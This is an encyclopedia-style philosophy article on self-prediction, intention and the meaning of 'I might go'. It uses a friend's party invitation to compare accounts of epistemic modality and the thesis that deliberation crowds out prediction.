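# Predicting one's own future decisions and what "I might do it" means

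## Predicting what you will do and deciding what to do

Self-prediction is forecasting one's own future behaviour, including acts one has not yet chosen. Unlike a weather forecaster, a person who predicts her own behaviour can make the prediction come true or prove it false. Philosophers study self-prediction in epistemology (the study of knowledge and belief) and the philosophy of action (the study of what it is to do something on purpose), and psychologists have measured how accurate people's predictions about themselves are. People say "I will go", "I'll probably go" and "I might go" about acts that are theirs to choose. Listeners usually understand well enough, although it is often unclear whether the speaker is making a prediction, announcing a decision or admitting that she has not made one.

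Suppose that on Monday Jonas invites his friend Mira to a party his sister is giving on Friday, and Mira says, "I might go."

When Mira says "I might go", she may be forecasting. Jonas has invited her to ten parties in the past two years, and she has gone to five. She likes the idea of a party on Mondays but is often tired by Friday. Knowing this, she tells Jonas there is a fair chance she will come. Jonas's sister, if she knew the same record, could say "Mira might go" on the same grounds. Or Mira may not have made up her mind. She sees reasons to go and reasons to stay at home, and she is telling Jonas that she has yet to weigh them. Or she may have already decided to stay at home, and is saying "I might go" as a kind way to refuse without saying "no".

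What Jonas should do next depends on whether Mira is making a forecast, is undecided, or is politely refusing. A forecast helps his sister plan the catering. If Mira is undecided, he can still try to persuade her, say by telling her who else is coming. If she is politely refusing, he should drop it. When he cannot tell, he can ask "How likely is it?" or "What does it depend on?" Someone making a forecast can easily answer the first from her record, while someone undecided can answer the second by listing what she is weighing. Someone who is politely refusing will probably find both questions awkward.

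### Evidence and reasons for acting

The modern discussion of the difference between predicting an act and deciding to do it starts with the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which compares "I am going to be sick" with "I am going to take a walk". The two sentences have the same grammar, but normally the first is a prediction and the second expresses an intention.

The same sentence can express either a prediction or an intention. Suppose a student says, "I am going to fail this exam." In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2004) explains that her justification would show which she meant. If she says that she has failed every other exam in the class, she is giving evidence for a prediction. If she says that she wants to annoy her parents, she is explaining what attracts her about failing, so she was expressing an intention. Under Anscombe's test,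 a statement about one's own future expresses an intention when the question "Why?" applies to it as a request for the point of the act. "Why are you going to be sick?" is a request for a cause, such as having eaten oysters. "Why are you going to take a walk?" is a request for the purpose of the walk, and "no particular reason" still counts as an answer.

Speaks points out a complication with the test. The student who means to fail might defend her statement by saying, "Because I always do what I want." That is evidence about the future, even though she was expressing an intention. Speaks replies that it works as evidence only if we assume she already intends to fail. He also notes that Anscombe did not stop her account there, because the contrast between evidence and reasons for acting itself needs explaining.

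The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, similarly compares predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. She describes these as two routes to the same view of your future, that you will lose. You reach the prediction by considering what makes a loss likely, such as your opponent being the better player. You reach the decision by considering what counts in favour of losing, perhaps that you have taken a bribe or would like a friend to win. Hieronymi ties the prediction to the question of *whether you will lose*, which you could ask about any player, and the decision to the question of *whether to lose*, which you can answer only for yourself. In answering the second question, you form an intention.

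A prediction, in this sense, is a view of what will happen that rests on evidence of what is likely. (Anscombe used the word more broadly, to include orders and expressions of intention, and called the evidence-based kind an "estimate".) Predictions come in degrees, which philosophers measure with a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone believes something. Since Mira came to five parties out of ten, Jonas might have a credence of 0.5 that she will come on Friday. A practical reason is a consideration for or against doing something. Mira has reasons on both sides, since an old friend will be at the party but she has to be at work early on Saturday.

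The same fact can serve as evidence of what someone will do and as a reason for doing it. Marušić and Schwenkler return to the exam to show this in *Intending is Believing*. A student might conclude from the test's difficulty that she will probably fail, or she might choose to fail because the test is difficult, to prove something. Mira knows that Jonas will be disappointed if she stays away. She can treat his disappointment as a reason to go, and also as evidence that she will go, since she has rarely managed to disappoint him. Whether the fact serves as evidence or as a practical reason depends on what Mira concludes from it and how, not on the fact itself.

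Mira can also use evidence in her thinking without predicting what she will do. Marušić and Schwenkler describe a man, Jack, who is considering whether to see a film, so he checks that the cinema is showing it and that he can get there in time. He is using evidence about the cinema to decide what to do. Mira does the same when she looks up the last tram home.

Marušić and Schwenkler would not accept all of Hieronymi's picture, however. They think there is a single factual question, what one is going to do, which a person can answer on practical grounds or on evidence. An intention, in their view, is a belief about what she will do that she holds on practical grounds. The long dispute over whether intending to do something involves believing that one will do it makes little difference here, because both sides distinguish a forecast from a decision by the kind of reason the person relies on.

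A person's position with regard to her own acts is also unusual because she can answer a question about what she will do by deciding. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, gives the example of ordering in a restaurant. He can simply tell the waiter what he would like, but to order for a friend who has not arrived, he must think back over what she has chosen before and what she has said about the food. Mira can likewise answer "Are you going on Friday?" by making up her mind, a method Jonas's sister does not have. Mira can also consult the record, as the sister would, and her "I might go" is hard to interpret because she has both methods.

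The two methods differ in what counts as a mistake. Anscombe illustrates this with a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man's list says butter but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and crossing out "butter" would not correct it. If the detective writes down butter when the man has bought margarine, the detective has to correct his list. Suppose that Mira has decided to go to the party and has written it in her diary under Friday, and that Jonas has bet his sister that Mira will come. If Mira forgets and stays at home, Jonas's prediction was wrong, but her diary entry was a good plan that she failed to carry out.

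A prediction that you will do something cannot take the place of a decision to do it, however confident you are. Hieronymi argues for this with a far-fetched example. You volunteer for an experiment, and neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control your thoughts. They tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. When lunchtime comes, that belief does not get you out of the chair. To walk intentionally, and not as a puppet whose legs someone else is moving, you have to decide to walk. The neuroscientists must therefore also bring about your decision, which you expected but had not yet made.

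Hieronymi allows a person to use her predictions in making decisions. You might decide to throw the match because you predict that you will lose it anyway and want to save your strength. The prediction is then one of your practical reasons, and you still have a decision to make. Hieronymi goes further and argues that someone can be certain of what she will choose and still go on to choose it, which other philosophers deny.

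### Open and settled decisions

By Tuesday evening Mira is thinking seriously about Friday. She would like to see her old friend, she dreads the early start, and she wonders whether an hour at the party would be worth the journey. She is deliberating, which means thinking about what to do before the question is settled. Her options are the acts she believes are hers to choose: going for the evening, going for an hour, or staying at home. Enjoying the party is not one of them, however much she hopes to. *Intending, Settling, and Relying* (Alonso 2017) reports a similar example from the philosopher David Velleman. You can aim to win a research fellowship and work hard for it, but you probably cannot intend to win it, because you know that the award is not up to you.

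The qualification "takes to be" matters because Alonso distinguishes the issues that are up to an agent from those the agent regards as up to her, and an issue can be of either kind without being of the other. If Jonas's sister has called off the party and nobody has told Mira, going to it is still one of Mira's options in the relevant sense. She can deliberate about going and decide to go, and she will find out her mistake later.

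Mira has an open decision until she settles what to do on Friday. On Wednesday she decides to go. She now has an intention, which is the state of having settled on going, even if she hasn't done anything about it yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates such "pure intending" with a person who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. An intention is not just a strong desire. On Tuesday Mira may have wanted to go more than she wanted anything else that week, but she was still undecided.

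Alonso finds that Velleman, Gilbert Harman and Michael Bratman, who disagree about much else, broadly agree about what settling a question involves. The inquiry stops, so Mira no longer weighs the old friend against the early start and can give her attention to other things. She also takes her going for granted in the rest of her thinking. She turns down the cinema for Friday and starts to consider what to bring and how to get home, which would have been idle questions before Wednesday. Schwenkler, writing alone, gives the example of someone who intends to go to a conference in February and therefore arranges the travel, books a hotel and keeps the days free.

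Bratman (1987) built a theory of intention on this planning role. He treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in over time and use to organise their activities and coordinate with one another. Yaffe (2022), in *What is an intention?*, describes the now dominant view among philosophers in similar terms. On this view, people whose intentions obey certain norms of rationality do not waste effort on questions they have already answered, and they can coordinate with their own past and future selves as well as with others. Mira's decision also helps Jonas, who can offer her a lift once she has told him that she has decided to go.

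Velleman also distinguishes two ways an intention can settle a question. It settles the question "notionally" when the agent regards the matter as resolved, and "actually" when it leads her to act. Mira's intention usually does both. If she comes down with flu on Friday afternoon, her intention has settled the question notionally since Wednesday, but it doesn't actually settle it, because she doesn't get to the party.

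A settled decision can still be reopened. On Thursday Mira's manager moves her Saturday shift forward to five in the morning, and she sensibly asks herself again whether to go. But someone who goes back over the whole question every evening when nothing has changed has probably not decided at all, even if she told her friends she had. There is no sharp line between having decided and not having decided, and a person may not know which side of it she is on.

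People easily confuse having settled on doing something with being likely to do it. On Thursday morning, before the news about her shift, Mira has settled on going to the party, though there is some chance that the trams will not run. Another guest, Petra, has not yet thought about the party, but she has never missed one, so Jonas is nearly certain that she will come even though she has not decided. "I'll probably go" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as "I might go". The speaker may have decided to go and be allowing for accidents, or she may be undecided and reporting what she tends to do.

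### Three questions about "I might"

When a speaker says "I will go", her words can be false in familiar ways. Anscombe distinguishes the speaker who lies, because she has no such intention, from the speaker who means it and then does not go. It is harder to say what a speaker claims about her own act when she says "I might go". If Mira says on Monday that she might go on Friday, neither going nor staying at home will show that what she said was false.

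Philosophers disagree about whether a person can, or should, have a credence about what she will choose before she has decided. Jonas can assign a probability to Mira's coming, and nobody finds that odd. On Tuesday evening Mira has the same record to go on and knows more besides, but her own answer will decide whether she comes.

Jonas would like to know whether to trust Mira's estimate of whether she will go over her record of going to five parties in ten. Mira has a further reason to care about her estimate, because it may affect what she does. If she tells herself on Tuesday that she will probably be too tired, she may stop looking for reasons to go.

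## What "I might do it" says

Most research on "might" concerns sentences like "It might be raining", where the speaker has no control over what happens. Philosophers and linguists call this kind of possibility epistemic, meaning that what some person or group knows does not rule it out. Mira's "I might go" looks like the same kind of sentence, but she can settle whether she goes by deciding, which causes problems for accounts that work well for sentences about rain.

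### What the speaker knows

The standard account goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore. *A Problem about Permission and Possibility* (Yablo 2011) quotes his view that "It's possible that I'm not sitting down now" means "I don't know that I am". On this account, Mira's "I might go" is true if nothing she knows rules out her going.

However, other people can correct a "might". In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality*, Katie says that Laura might be in the living room. Julia, who knows that Laura left for Hungary that morning, says that she can't be, and Katie admits that she was wrong. If Katie had only been reporting the limits of her own knowledge, she would not have been wrong, since she did not know where Laura was.

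Defenders of the standard account have responded by counting other people's knowledge as well as the speaker's. One version adds the audience's knowledge, so what Julia knows makes Katie's remark false. Another adds the knowledge of a wider community. If someone asks you whether the universe might expand forever, for example, you can sensibly reply that only a scientist would know.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a case that people's actual knowledge doesn't seem to explain. The mate of a salvage ship makes mistakes working from an old log and says that a wreck may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful reading would show that the ship went down at least thirty miles further south, and Hacking judged the mate's remark false. To fit this case, a further version counts a "might" statement as false if members of the community could rule out the possibility by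 some relevant investigation. The investigation has to be relevant because a student in an exam can truly say that the answer might be "Gettier", although a look at her textbook would show that it isn't.

These wider versions have strange results for a person's own acts. On the audience version, if Jonas knows Mira well enough to know that she will stay at home, her "I might go" is false even while she is weighing her reasons. On the investigation version, if making up your mind were a way of finding out what you will do, Mira's "I might go" on Monday would have been false whenever she ended up deciding to stay at home. A defender can reply that deciding is not a relevant investigation, which seems right, but only because deciding is not an investigation at all.

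Yablo has two objections that apply whatever the sentence is about. First, if a building is on fire and everyone but Bob has escaped, you are afraid that Bob might still be in his office. You are not afraid that you don't know he is elsewhere, because your fear is about Bob and not your information. Second, Yablo argues that the wider versions would make "might" too risky to use. On those versions, you would be mistaken to say that Bob might be in his office if someone had just seen him board a plane. You usually can't be confident that nobody has, so your claim could easily be false.

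### A proposal to keep a possibility open

Mandelkern (2019), in *How to do things with modals*, starts from what people do with "might". Suppose you say that John might be in his office and a colleague answers, "No, he is in England." By saying "might", you were proposing that you both go on treating it as possible that John is in his office. Your colleague is rejecting that proposal, without denying that John could have been there for all you knew.

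Pooling everyone's knowledge does not explain this. If you are in a large group and notice that John's office light is on, you can say he might be there even though you suspect someone in the group knows better.

Mandelkern thinks that "might" sentences state information about the common ground, which is everything that the people in a conversation accept, accept that they all accept, and so on. Some other philosophers have concluded that these sentences state no information. On Mandelkern's account, "I might go" means that Mira's going is compatible with the common ground as it will be after she and Jonas accept or reject her remark. If they accept it, they jointly accept that they have left open the possibility that she will go. Jointly accepting this is enough to leave the possibility open, so their acceptance makes the remark true. If they both reject it, it becomes part of the common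 ground that she will stay at home.

A speaker can also use "might" to reopen a question that others had considered settled. In one of Yablo's examples, everyone expects John, Paul, George and Ringo at a party until someone tells them that Ringo might not make it. They then stop counting on Ringo but still expect the other three.

So when Mira says "I might go", she is asking Jonas not to rule her out. His sister can act on that by buying enough food for one more guest. But Mira could ask this because she is predicting from her past behavior or because she has not decided, and Jonas would not know which.

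### What the circumstances leave open

Harr (2019), in *Epistemic "Might"*, argues that "might" concerns what the circumstances leave open, not what anyone knows. His evidence is how people explain why a "might" sentence is true. Suppose someone says that John might be contagious. You can agree and add that the only reason he might be is that he works in an old hospital ward. It would be odd to say instead that the only reason is that nobody has seen his test results. That explanation would have been fine if the first speaker had said "It's plausible that John is contagious". Harr concludes that "plausible", unlike "might", concerns people's information.

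Listeners still gather that the speaker is uncertain. According to Harr, this is because they assume she cares whether the thing is actually true, as people who talk about what the circumstances leave open usually do. They infer that she would have told them if she knew.

By Harr's test, an unfinished decision is one of the circumstances that leave an action open, more like the hospital ward than the missing test results. Suppose Jonas tells his sister that Mira might come. His sister can naturally reply that the only reason Mira might come is that she hasn't made up her mind yet. It would be odd to reply that the only reason is that Jonas doesn't know what Mira has decided.

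However, Jonas can also say, "She might come. I don't know what she's decided." That seems acceptable even if Mira privately decided days ago to stay home. To count the remark as true, Harr would have to exclude Mira's decision from the relevant circumstances, even though her indecision seemed to be one of them.

### "May be so" and "may be done"

People use "may" for permission as well as for possibility, and Yablo explores whether the two uses, "may be done" and "may be so", work in the same way. He saw a notice on a projection screen warning that, if the equipment was off campus, "it may be stolen". The notice meant that someone had perhaps stolen the projector, but a mischievous reader could take it as permission to steal it. An air-crash investigator and a rebel leader could both say that sabotage is not ruled out. The investigator would mean that it possibly happened, while the rebel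 leader, speaking before the crash, would mean that her followers are allowed to do it.

Yablo supports the parallel with speakers who say "might" although they know the answer. A voter who believes in the secrecy of the ballot does not hide that he has decided how to vote, but when you ask about a particular candidate he says, "I might and I might not." A debtor with a cheque in his pocket knows he will pay today, but he tells his creditor that it might have to wait until tomorrow, because the loan is not due until Friday and he reserves the right not to pay early. Yablo thinks these speakers are marking a limit on what they will commit to. He points out that the voter would be lying if he said "I don't know whether I'll vote for him", but is not lying when he says he might.

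The voter's reply is weaker evidence than the debtor's, since "I might and I might not" is also a common way of refusing to answer. The debtor is telling his creditor something true and useful, namely that the creditor cannot hold him to paying today.

Permission can also help to explain which possibilities a "might" adds. Yablo borrows a game from the philosopher David Lewis in which one player gives another orders and permissions. Let *S* be the set of courses of events that are permissible so far. An order shrinks *S* to those in which the second player obeys it. A permission enlarges *S*, and Lewis's problem was to say which courses of events it adds. Suppose the second player is under orders to work every day and then gets permission to take Friday off. Taking both Friday and Saturday off is one way of not working on Friday, but he still may not do that. "Might" raises the same problem.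 If Mira had told Jonas that she was staying at home and now says "I might come after all", he should allow for her coming, but not for her bringing ten friends.

"Or" also works the same way in both uses. "You can go or stay" normally means that you may do either. Likewise, if Mira says "I might go to the party or to the cinema", Jonas will assume that she is considering both. The standard account does not explain this. Under that account, her statement is true if her knowledge leaves the party open, even if she has ruled out the cinema.

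### An open decision

If Jonas asks "Are you coming?" and Mira says "I might", he will probably take her to mean that she has not decided. This open-decision reading is available only for acts the speaker thinks are up to her. An early source for it is Hampshire and Hart's *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958), which connects deciding to do something with being certain that one will do it. If the two go together, someone who has not decided is also uncertain, and "I might go" can express both.

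Hieronymi gives reasons to distinguish being uncertain about your future from having a decision still to make. Suppose you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of developing into a terminal illness, and none of your decisions can change that chance. You are uncertain and can say "I might become ill", but you have no decision to make about it. Now suppose a friend who knows you very well is confident that you will adopt a child. You trust her and become confident too, although you have not decided and do not yet see the reasons as she expects you to. Hieronymi calls your future open in this case because it depends on your decision, however sure you are of what you will decide. If Hieronymi is right that such cases are possible, "I might not adopt" could be false on the standard account while your decision is still open.

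Lennertz's account of "I will" in *Uncertainty and Intention* (2023) offers a model for how Jonas gets from "I might go" to the thought that Mira is undecided. Suppose you and your roommate are out of eggs, and you say, "I will go to the store today." According to Lennertz, you directly express a belief that you will go and indirectly express an intention to go. Your roommate can work out the intention because you want eggs and going to the store is under your control. A predictable sleepwalker could say the same sentence before a nap to predict where she will end up, without expressing any intention. A speaker can also cancel the suggestion of an intention, without taking back her belief that she will go, by adding that a friend will drag her there against her will.

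"I might" passes the same tests. A sleepwalker who says "I might walk to the shop tonight" is not weighing whether to do it. And Mira could say, "I might go on Friday. I've decided to stay in, but Jonas usually manages to drag me along." Her second sentence cancels the suggestion that she is undecided, but the first is still acceptable. So the open-decision reading is probably an inference listeners make rather than a second meaning of "might". This inference can be added to any of the general accounts, none of which can explain what Jonas learns from Mira's answer without it.

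### "I could"

"I could go" often means that Mira would manage to go if she chose to. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains this use in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) through simple planning programs from early artificial intelligence research. One such program keeps a growing collection of states that it has a way to reach from the starting point. Similarly, a driver in San Jose who knows the way to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can add Berkeley to her own collection, whether or not she wants to go there. The program has to treat its basic actions as available from the start, or it would have nothing to search through. Yudkowsky suggests that "I could" means that the speaker has a way to reach the outcome in this sense, and that it should be followed by "if I wanted". "I could jump off that cliff" can then be true of someone who will certainly never choose to jump.

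*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) gives a more exact definition. An agent can do something, in the sense that matters for choice, if some available decision would bring it about. A decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. Which way you turn at a junction on a hike depends on what you believe and want, but if you fall out of a helicopter, you will hit the ground regardless. Schwarz mentions decisions because a different state of mind could also include the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which you cannot adopt just by deciding to. He leaves some cases vague, such as whether a person with a severe fear of spiders can touch one.

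Reachability explains why "I could go, but I won't" makes sense, because Mira has a way of getting to the party and has chosen not to use it. "I might go, but I won't" is odd. Yudkowsky notes that people also use "could" to assign at least a small probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time". In that use, "I could have a heart attack tonight, but I won't" is as odd as the sentence with "might".

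The standard account explains the oddness by saying that Mira presents herself as knowing she won't go when she says "I won't", and denies knowing it when she says "I might". Yablo, who credits the point to the philosopher Seth Yalcin, finds this insufficient because the oddness remains when Mira is only supposing and doesn't claim to know anything. "Suppose I will stay at home and don't know it" makes sense, but "Suppose I might go and I won't" does not.

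On the proposal account, Mira asks Jonas to keep open the possibility that she will go and then immediately asks him to rule it out, which explains why he would be confused. It is harder to explain on Harr's account why "I might" followed by "I won't" sounds odd, since circumstances can leave open something that will not happen. On that account, "I won't" conflicts only with the uncertainty that "I might" implies, and speakers can usually cancel what they merely imply. The open-decision reading fits the oddness, but the oddness is little evidence for it, because "It might rain, but it won't" sounds just as odd and nobody decides whether it rains.

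A rival explanation is that "could" expresses ignorance. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, a post its author does not currently endorse, traces the feeling that one could do several things to a limit on programs that make choices. In general, such a program cannot work out its choice in advance, because a programmer could build it to do the opposite of whatever it had worked out. But if "I could" expressed only this ignorance, "I could go, but I won't" should sound odd too. It doesn't, so reachability better explains the ordinary use.

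Even so, a decision can affect what people say they can do. In an example from *I Believe I Can φ*, by Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, Ann asks John to dinner, and he replies, "I'm not able to go; I'm going to a movie." John has only decided to see the film, and he would succeed if he tried to have dinner with Ann, yet his reply can naturally be heard as true. Mandelkern and his colleagues propose that "can" covers only actions that the context treats as available, and that John has made dinner unavailable by deciding against it. Ann can make it available again by telling him to skip the film. Mira could likewise tell Jonas that she isn't able to, and he could respond by telling her to change her decision.

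### Mira's sentence in four states

Suppose Mira says "I might go" in one of four states of mind. She may still be deciding whether to go. She may have decided to go but be unsure whether the trams will run. She may have decided to go but doubt that she will stick to it on Friday, when she is tired. Or she may have decided to stay at home and be using "I might" as a polite refusal. The table applies each account to these four cases.

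| Account | Still weighing it | Decided to go, unsure of the trams | Decided to go, unsure of her resolve | Decided against, being polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account, speaker's knowledge | True, unless she already knows she won't go | True, but she could say more | True, but she could say more | False, if she knows she won't go |
| Proposal (Mandelkern) | Sincere | Sincere | Sincere | Insincere, but true if Jonas accepts it |
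| Circumstances (Harr) | True | True | True | True but misleading, or false if her decision is one of the circumstances |
| Commitment (Yablo) | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable if she reserves the right to come |
| Open-decision reading | Correct | Misleading | Misleading, unless the doubt has reopened the question | Misleading |

When Mira is worried about the trams, "I might go" is true on the general accounts but unhelpful. Jonas will probably think she is undecided and try to persuade her instead of offering the lift she needs. She would do better to say "I'm coming if the trams run" or "I might not make it".

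If Mira doubts her own resolve, a phone call on Friday afternoon may help, but a lift will not. The standard account treats this doubt like the doubt about the trams, since either way she doesn't know whether she will be there. The difference matters for the open-decision reading because a broken tram line would stop her from carrying out her decision, while tiredness might lead her to change it. If her doubt is strong enough, it may be unclear whether she has decided at all.

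The accounts disagree most about the polite refusal. On the standard account, Mira's remark that she might come is false if she knows, from having decided to stay at home, that she won't. On Mandelkern's account, if Jonas accepts the remark, they are both treating it as possible in their conversation that she will come, so the remark is true even though she has privately ruled out coming. She has still asked him to take seriously a possibility that she does not take seriously herself.

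Yablo's debtor offers Mira little defence, though she too could reserve the right to change her mind. The debtor wants his creditor to understand that he is reserving a right, and Yablo's voter does not hide that he has decided. Mira, however, hopes that Jonas will either believe she is undecided or understand that she is refusing. If he believes her and later learns that she had decided before she spoke, he can reasonably feel misled.

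### "No, you won't"

Suppose that Petra has known Mira for years and hears her say that she might go. "No, you won't," says Petra. "You always say that, and then you stay home." People reply this way even when they know that the "might" claim is consistent with everything the speaker knows. In an example from the linguist Kai von Fintel and the philosopher Anthony Gillies, Blofeld says that Bond might be in Zürich. Leiter, who is listening from London, knows that Bond is not in Zürich. He is inclined to say "That's false," although nothing that Blofeld or his companions know rules Zürich out.

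This counts against the simplest version of the standard account, which implies that Petra is telling Mira she is wrong about what she herself knows. On the proposal account, Petra is refusing to treat Mira's going as a live possibility. On Harr's account, they disagree about what the circumstances leave open.

But Mira can reply "I haven't decided yet" without taking anything back. Petra may be right about what will happen, while Mira is right that she has not made up her mind. Katie could not sensibly tell Julia that she had yet to decide whether Laura was in the living room. Mira could also say "You're probably right" and treat her own remark as a forecast that Petra has improved. These two possible replies suggest that "I might go" can convey both a forecast and an open decision.

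Petra might also object, "No, you can't, you promised to babysit for me on Friday." She is then ruling out Mira's going as something to be done, in Yablo's sense, by reminding her of a practical reason against it. She isn't predicting what Mira will do.

Suppose that on Wednesday Mira had decided to stay at home. On a relativist account, that would have made her "I might go" on Monday false, because the truth of a "might" sentence depends on who is assessing it and what that person knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of relativism with a game of hide-and-seek. Ian says that Mara might be in the kitchen, since nobody has looked there. His reasoning is good, but Mara, listening from the closet, is also right to think that he is wrong. By the same standard, once Mira knows that she will stay at home, she ought to judge Monday's remark false. That seems unfair,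 since she had not decided on Monday.

Past-tense sentences support Mira. Boylan's *What the Future 'Might' Brings* describes Alice, who searched her bedroom on Sunday for keys that were in the living room. On Monday she can explain that she looked in the bedroom because the keys might have been there, although she now knows they weren't. Similarly, Mira can say on Thursday that she had kept Friday free because she might have been going to a party. Both explanations depend on the speaker's situation at the earlier time.

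Katie took back her remark because she had missed the fact that Laura had already left for Hungary when she made it. Mira, however, had not yet decided on Monday, so there was no decision for anyone to miss, although Petra could have had good evidence of what Mira would decide.

Boylan also finds that knowledge restricts what people can say about future possibilities. On Monday night, Alice leaves her keys in the kitchen, knowing she will have forgotten where they are by morning. On Tuesday she will be able to say "The keys might be on the nightstand". But on Monday night she cannot say "Tomorrow my keys might be on the nightstand", even though she foresees her ignorance. Boylan infers that a possibility people have ruled out stays ruled out unless they lose information.

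Decisions are easier to reverse. After deciding on Wednesday to go, Mira can say, "By Friday I might have changed my mind." When her manager moves her shift on Thursday, she can say, "I might not go after all," although she has forgotten nothing. A defender of the standard account can reply that on Wednesday she knew only that she intended to go, not that she would. This is reasonable, but it requires that a person can decide to do something without knowing that she will do it.

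### How likely is "might"?

Mira can say "I might go" whether her chance of going is 5% or 50%. On the standard account, this is because her knowledge either rules out her going or doesn't, with no degrees in between. Jonas can therefore sensibly ask, "How likely is it?" If she had said "I'll probably go", he would already have part of the answer, since that expresses high confidence, as Lennertz notes.

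Hearing that something might be true can change what someone does, even if it gives them no new information. In *This Paper Might Change Your Mind*, Dever and Schiller imagine James choosing between a coin gamble and a die gamble. The coin gives him a peach for heads or a plum for tails. The die gives him a persimmon for a six or a pomegranate for any other number. He values a peach at 4, a persimmon at 3, a pomegranate at 2 and a plum at 1. The coin gamble is worth 4/2 + 1/2 = 2.5 to him, and the die gamble is worth (5 × 2 + 3)/6, or about 2.17, so he prefers the coin. Then someone tells him that the peach might be rotten, and he switches to the die.

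James may already have allowed for this. If he values a fresh peach at 5 and a rotten one at −5, and thinks one peach in ten is rotten, a peach is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 to him, as before. On the usual theory he has no reason to switch, because he has learned nothing that changes these probabilities. Dever and Schiller attribute the switch to a change in what he attends to. They propose that people value a broad outcome, such as getting a peach, by the value of a typical case. When James hears that the peach might be rotten, he starts to consider fresh and rotten peaches as separate outcomes, so his valuation can change while his probabilities stay the same.

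Jonas's sister could react in the same way to hearing that Mira might come. She may already have thought there was an even chance of it, but now she considers what she would serve if Mira came, and buys something without meat. If she wants to know how likely it is, she can use Mira's record of coming to five parties in ten. Some philosophers deny that Mira herself can assign a probability to her coming while she is still deciding.

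## The view that deliberation leaves no room for prediction

On Tuesday evening, while Mira is still deciding whether to go to the party, Jonas has a credence of 0.5 that she will come. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a rational agent in Mira's position has no such credence of her own. A credence that one will take a given option, held while still deliberating about it, is called an option-credence. Levi's slogan for the view was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, wrote that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to suppose that people have probabilities for things they can bring about as they please.

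The thesis applies only to the person who is deliberating, and only to the act she is deliberating about. Jonas can have a credence about what Mira will do on Friday, and Mira can have one about what Jonas will do. The word "prediction" is also a little misleading. Hájek (2016) points out in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that someone who gives each of a million lottery tickets a one-in-a-million chance of winning has not predicted which ticket will win. Spohn and Levi meant to exclude such noncommittal credences too.

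Many people find the thesis appealing because they think it is connected to free will. Hájek, its most thorough critic, replies that Jonas also regards Mira as free, and nobody objects to his having a credence about what she will do. Jennie Louise described a more careful version of the thought, on which you see yourself as an object moved by causes when you predict your own act, and as an agent when you deliberate. Hájek similarly replies that Jonas may predict what Mira will do by imagining himself in her place and thinking through her reasons, which does not deny that she is an agent. Spohn and Levi relied on more exact arguments.

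### No certainty, no credence or no use

The slogan can mean that Mira cannot be certain what she will choose, that she cannot have any credence about it, or that she cannot use such a credence in choosing.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, calls the claim about certainty the weak thesis and words it as the claim that an agent does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that this was not quite right. Mira can be certain that she will do one of the things she is considering, as long as she is not certain which. Levi also distinguished a probability of 0 from impossibility. If you could toss a fair coin forever, the probability that the proportion of heads would not settle at one half is 0, but that outcome is still possible. Levi's own weak thesis is that each of Mira's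 options must remain a serious possibility for her, that is, compatible with everything she fully believes. Hieronymi would reject even this, because she thinks a person can be certain what she will choose and still have the choice to make.

The strong thesis is the claim about credence, that Mira has no probability at all for going, not even 0.5. Levi and Spohn both defended something like it. But Levi denied that he or Spohn had accused people with credences about their own options of contradicting themselves. He wrote that an agent could have such credences, but that they would be a by-product, "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, likewise describes the thesis as a claim about use, that while you are deliberating it is not rational to take into account predictions of what you are likely to do.

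Rabinowicz suggests a milder reading of the strong thesis. On Monday, before she began deliberating, Mira could use her record of going to five parties in ten to estimate her chance of going on Friday. She still remembers this record on Tuesday, so it is hard to see why the estimate should disappear. The part of her mind that assesses how likely things are might keep the estimate, while the part that makes choices works without it. Mira could then switch between seeing Friday as something to predict and as something to decide, but she could not do both at once.

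### The betting argument

Spohn and Levi both started from the common idea that you can tell a person's credence from the bets they will accept. Suppose a bet costs C and pays S if you win. Rabinowicz calls the bet fair for you if you would be willing either to buy it or to sell it at that price, and he calls C divided by S your betting rate. If Jonas has a credence of 0.5 that Mira will stay at home, he should pay up to 1 for a bet that pays 2 if she does, and up to 5 for a bet that pays 10, so his betting rate is 0.5 in both cases.

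Suppose someone offers the same bets to Mira. Going to the party is worth 10 to her and staying at home is worth 9, in the same units as the bets, so without a bet she goes. If she buys a bet on staying and then stays, she ends up with 9 + S − C. If S − C is more than 1, she prefers that to the 10 she would get by going without a bet, so the most she will pay is S − 1.

| Bet pays, if Mira stays | Jonas's highest price | Jonas's betting rate | Mira's highest price | Mira's betting rate |
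|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.9 |

Mira's rate rises with the size of the prize, although what she knows about herself hasn't changed. As Spohn put it, an agent's readiness to bet on her own act depends only on the gain. If the gain makes that act her best option, she takes the bet and does the act, and otherwise she refuses the bet.

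The problem gets worse if Mira can also sell the bet. She would accept any price above zero for the bet that pays 5, because she could then go to the party and avoid paying out. So she would buy it for as much as 4 and sell it for almost nothing. Jonas would buy and sell at the same price, 2.5, which is why we can infer a credence from his bets.

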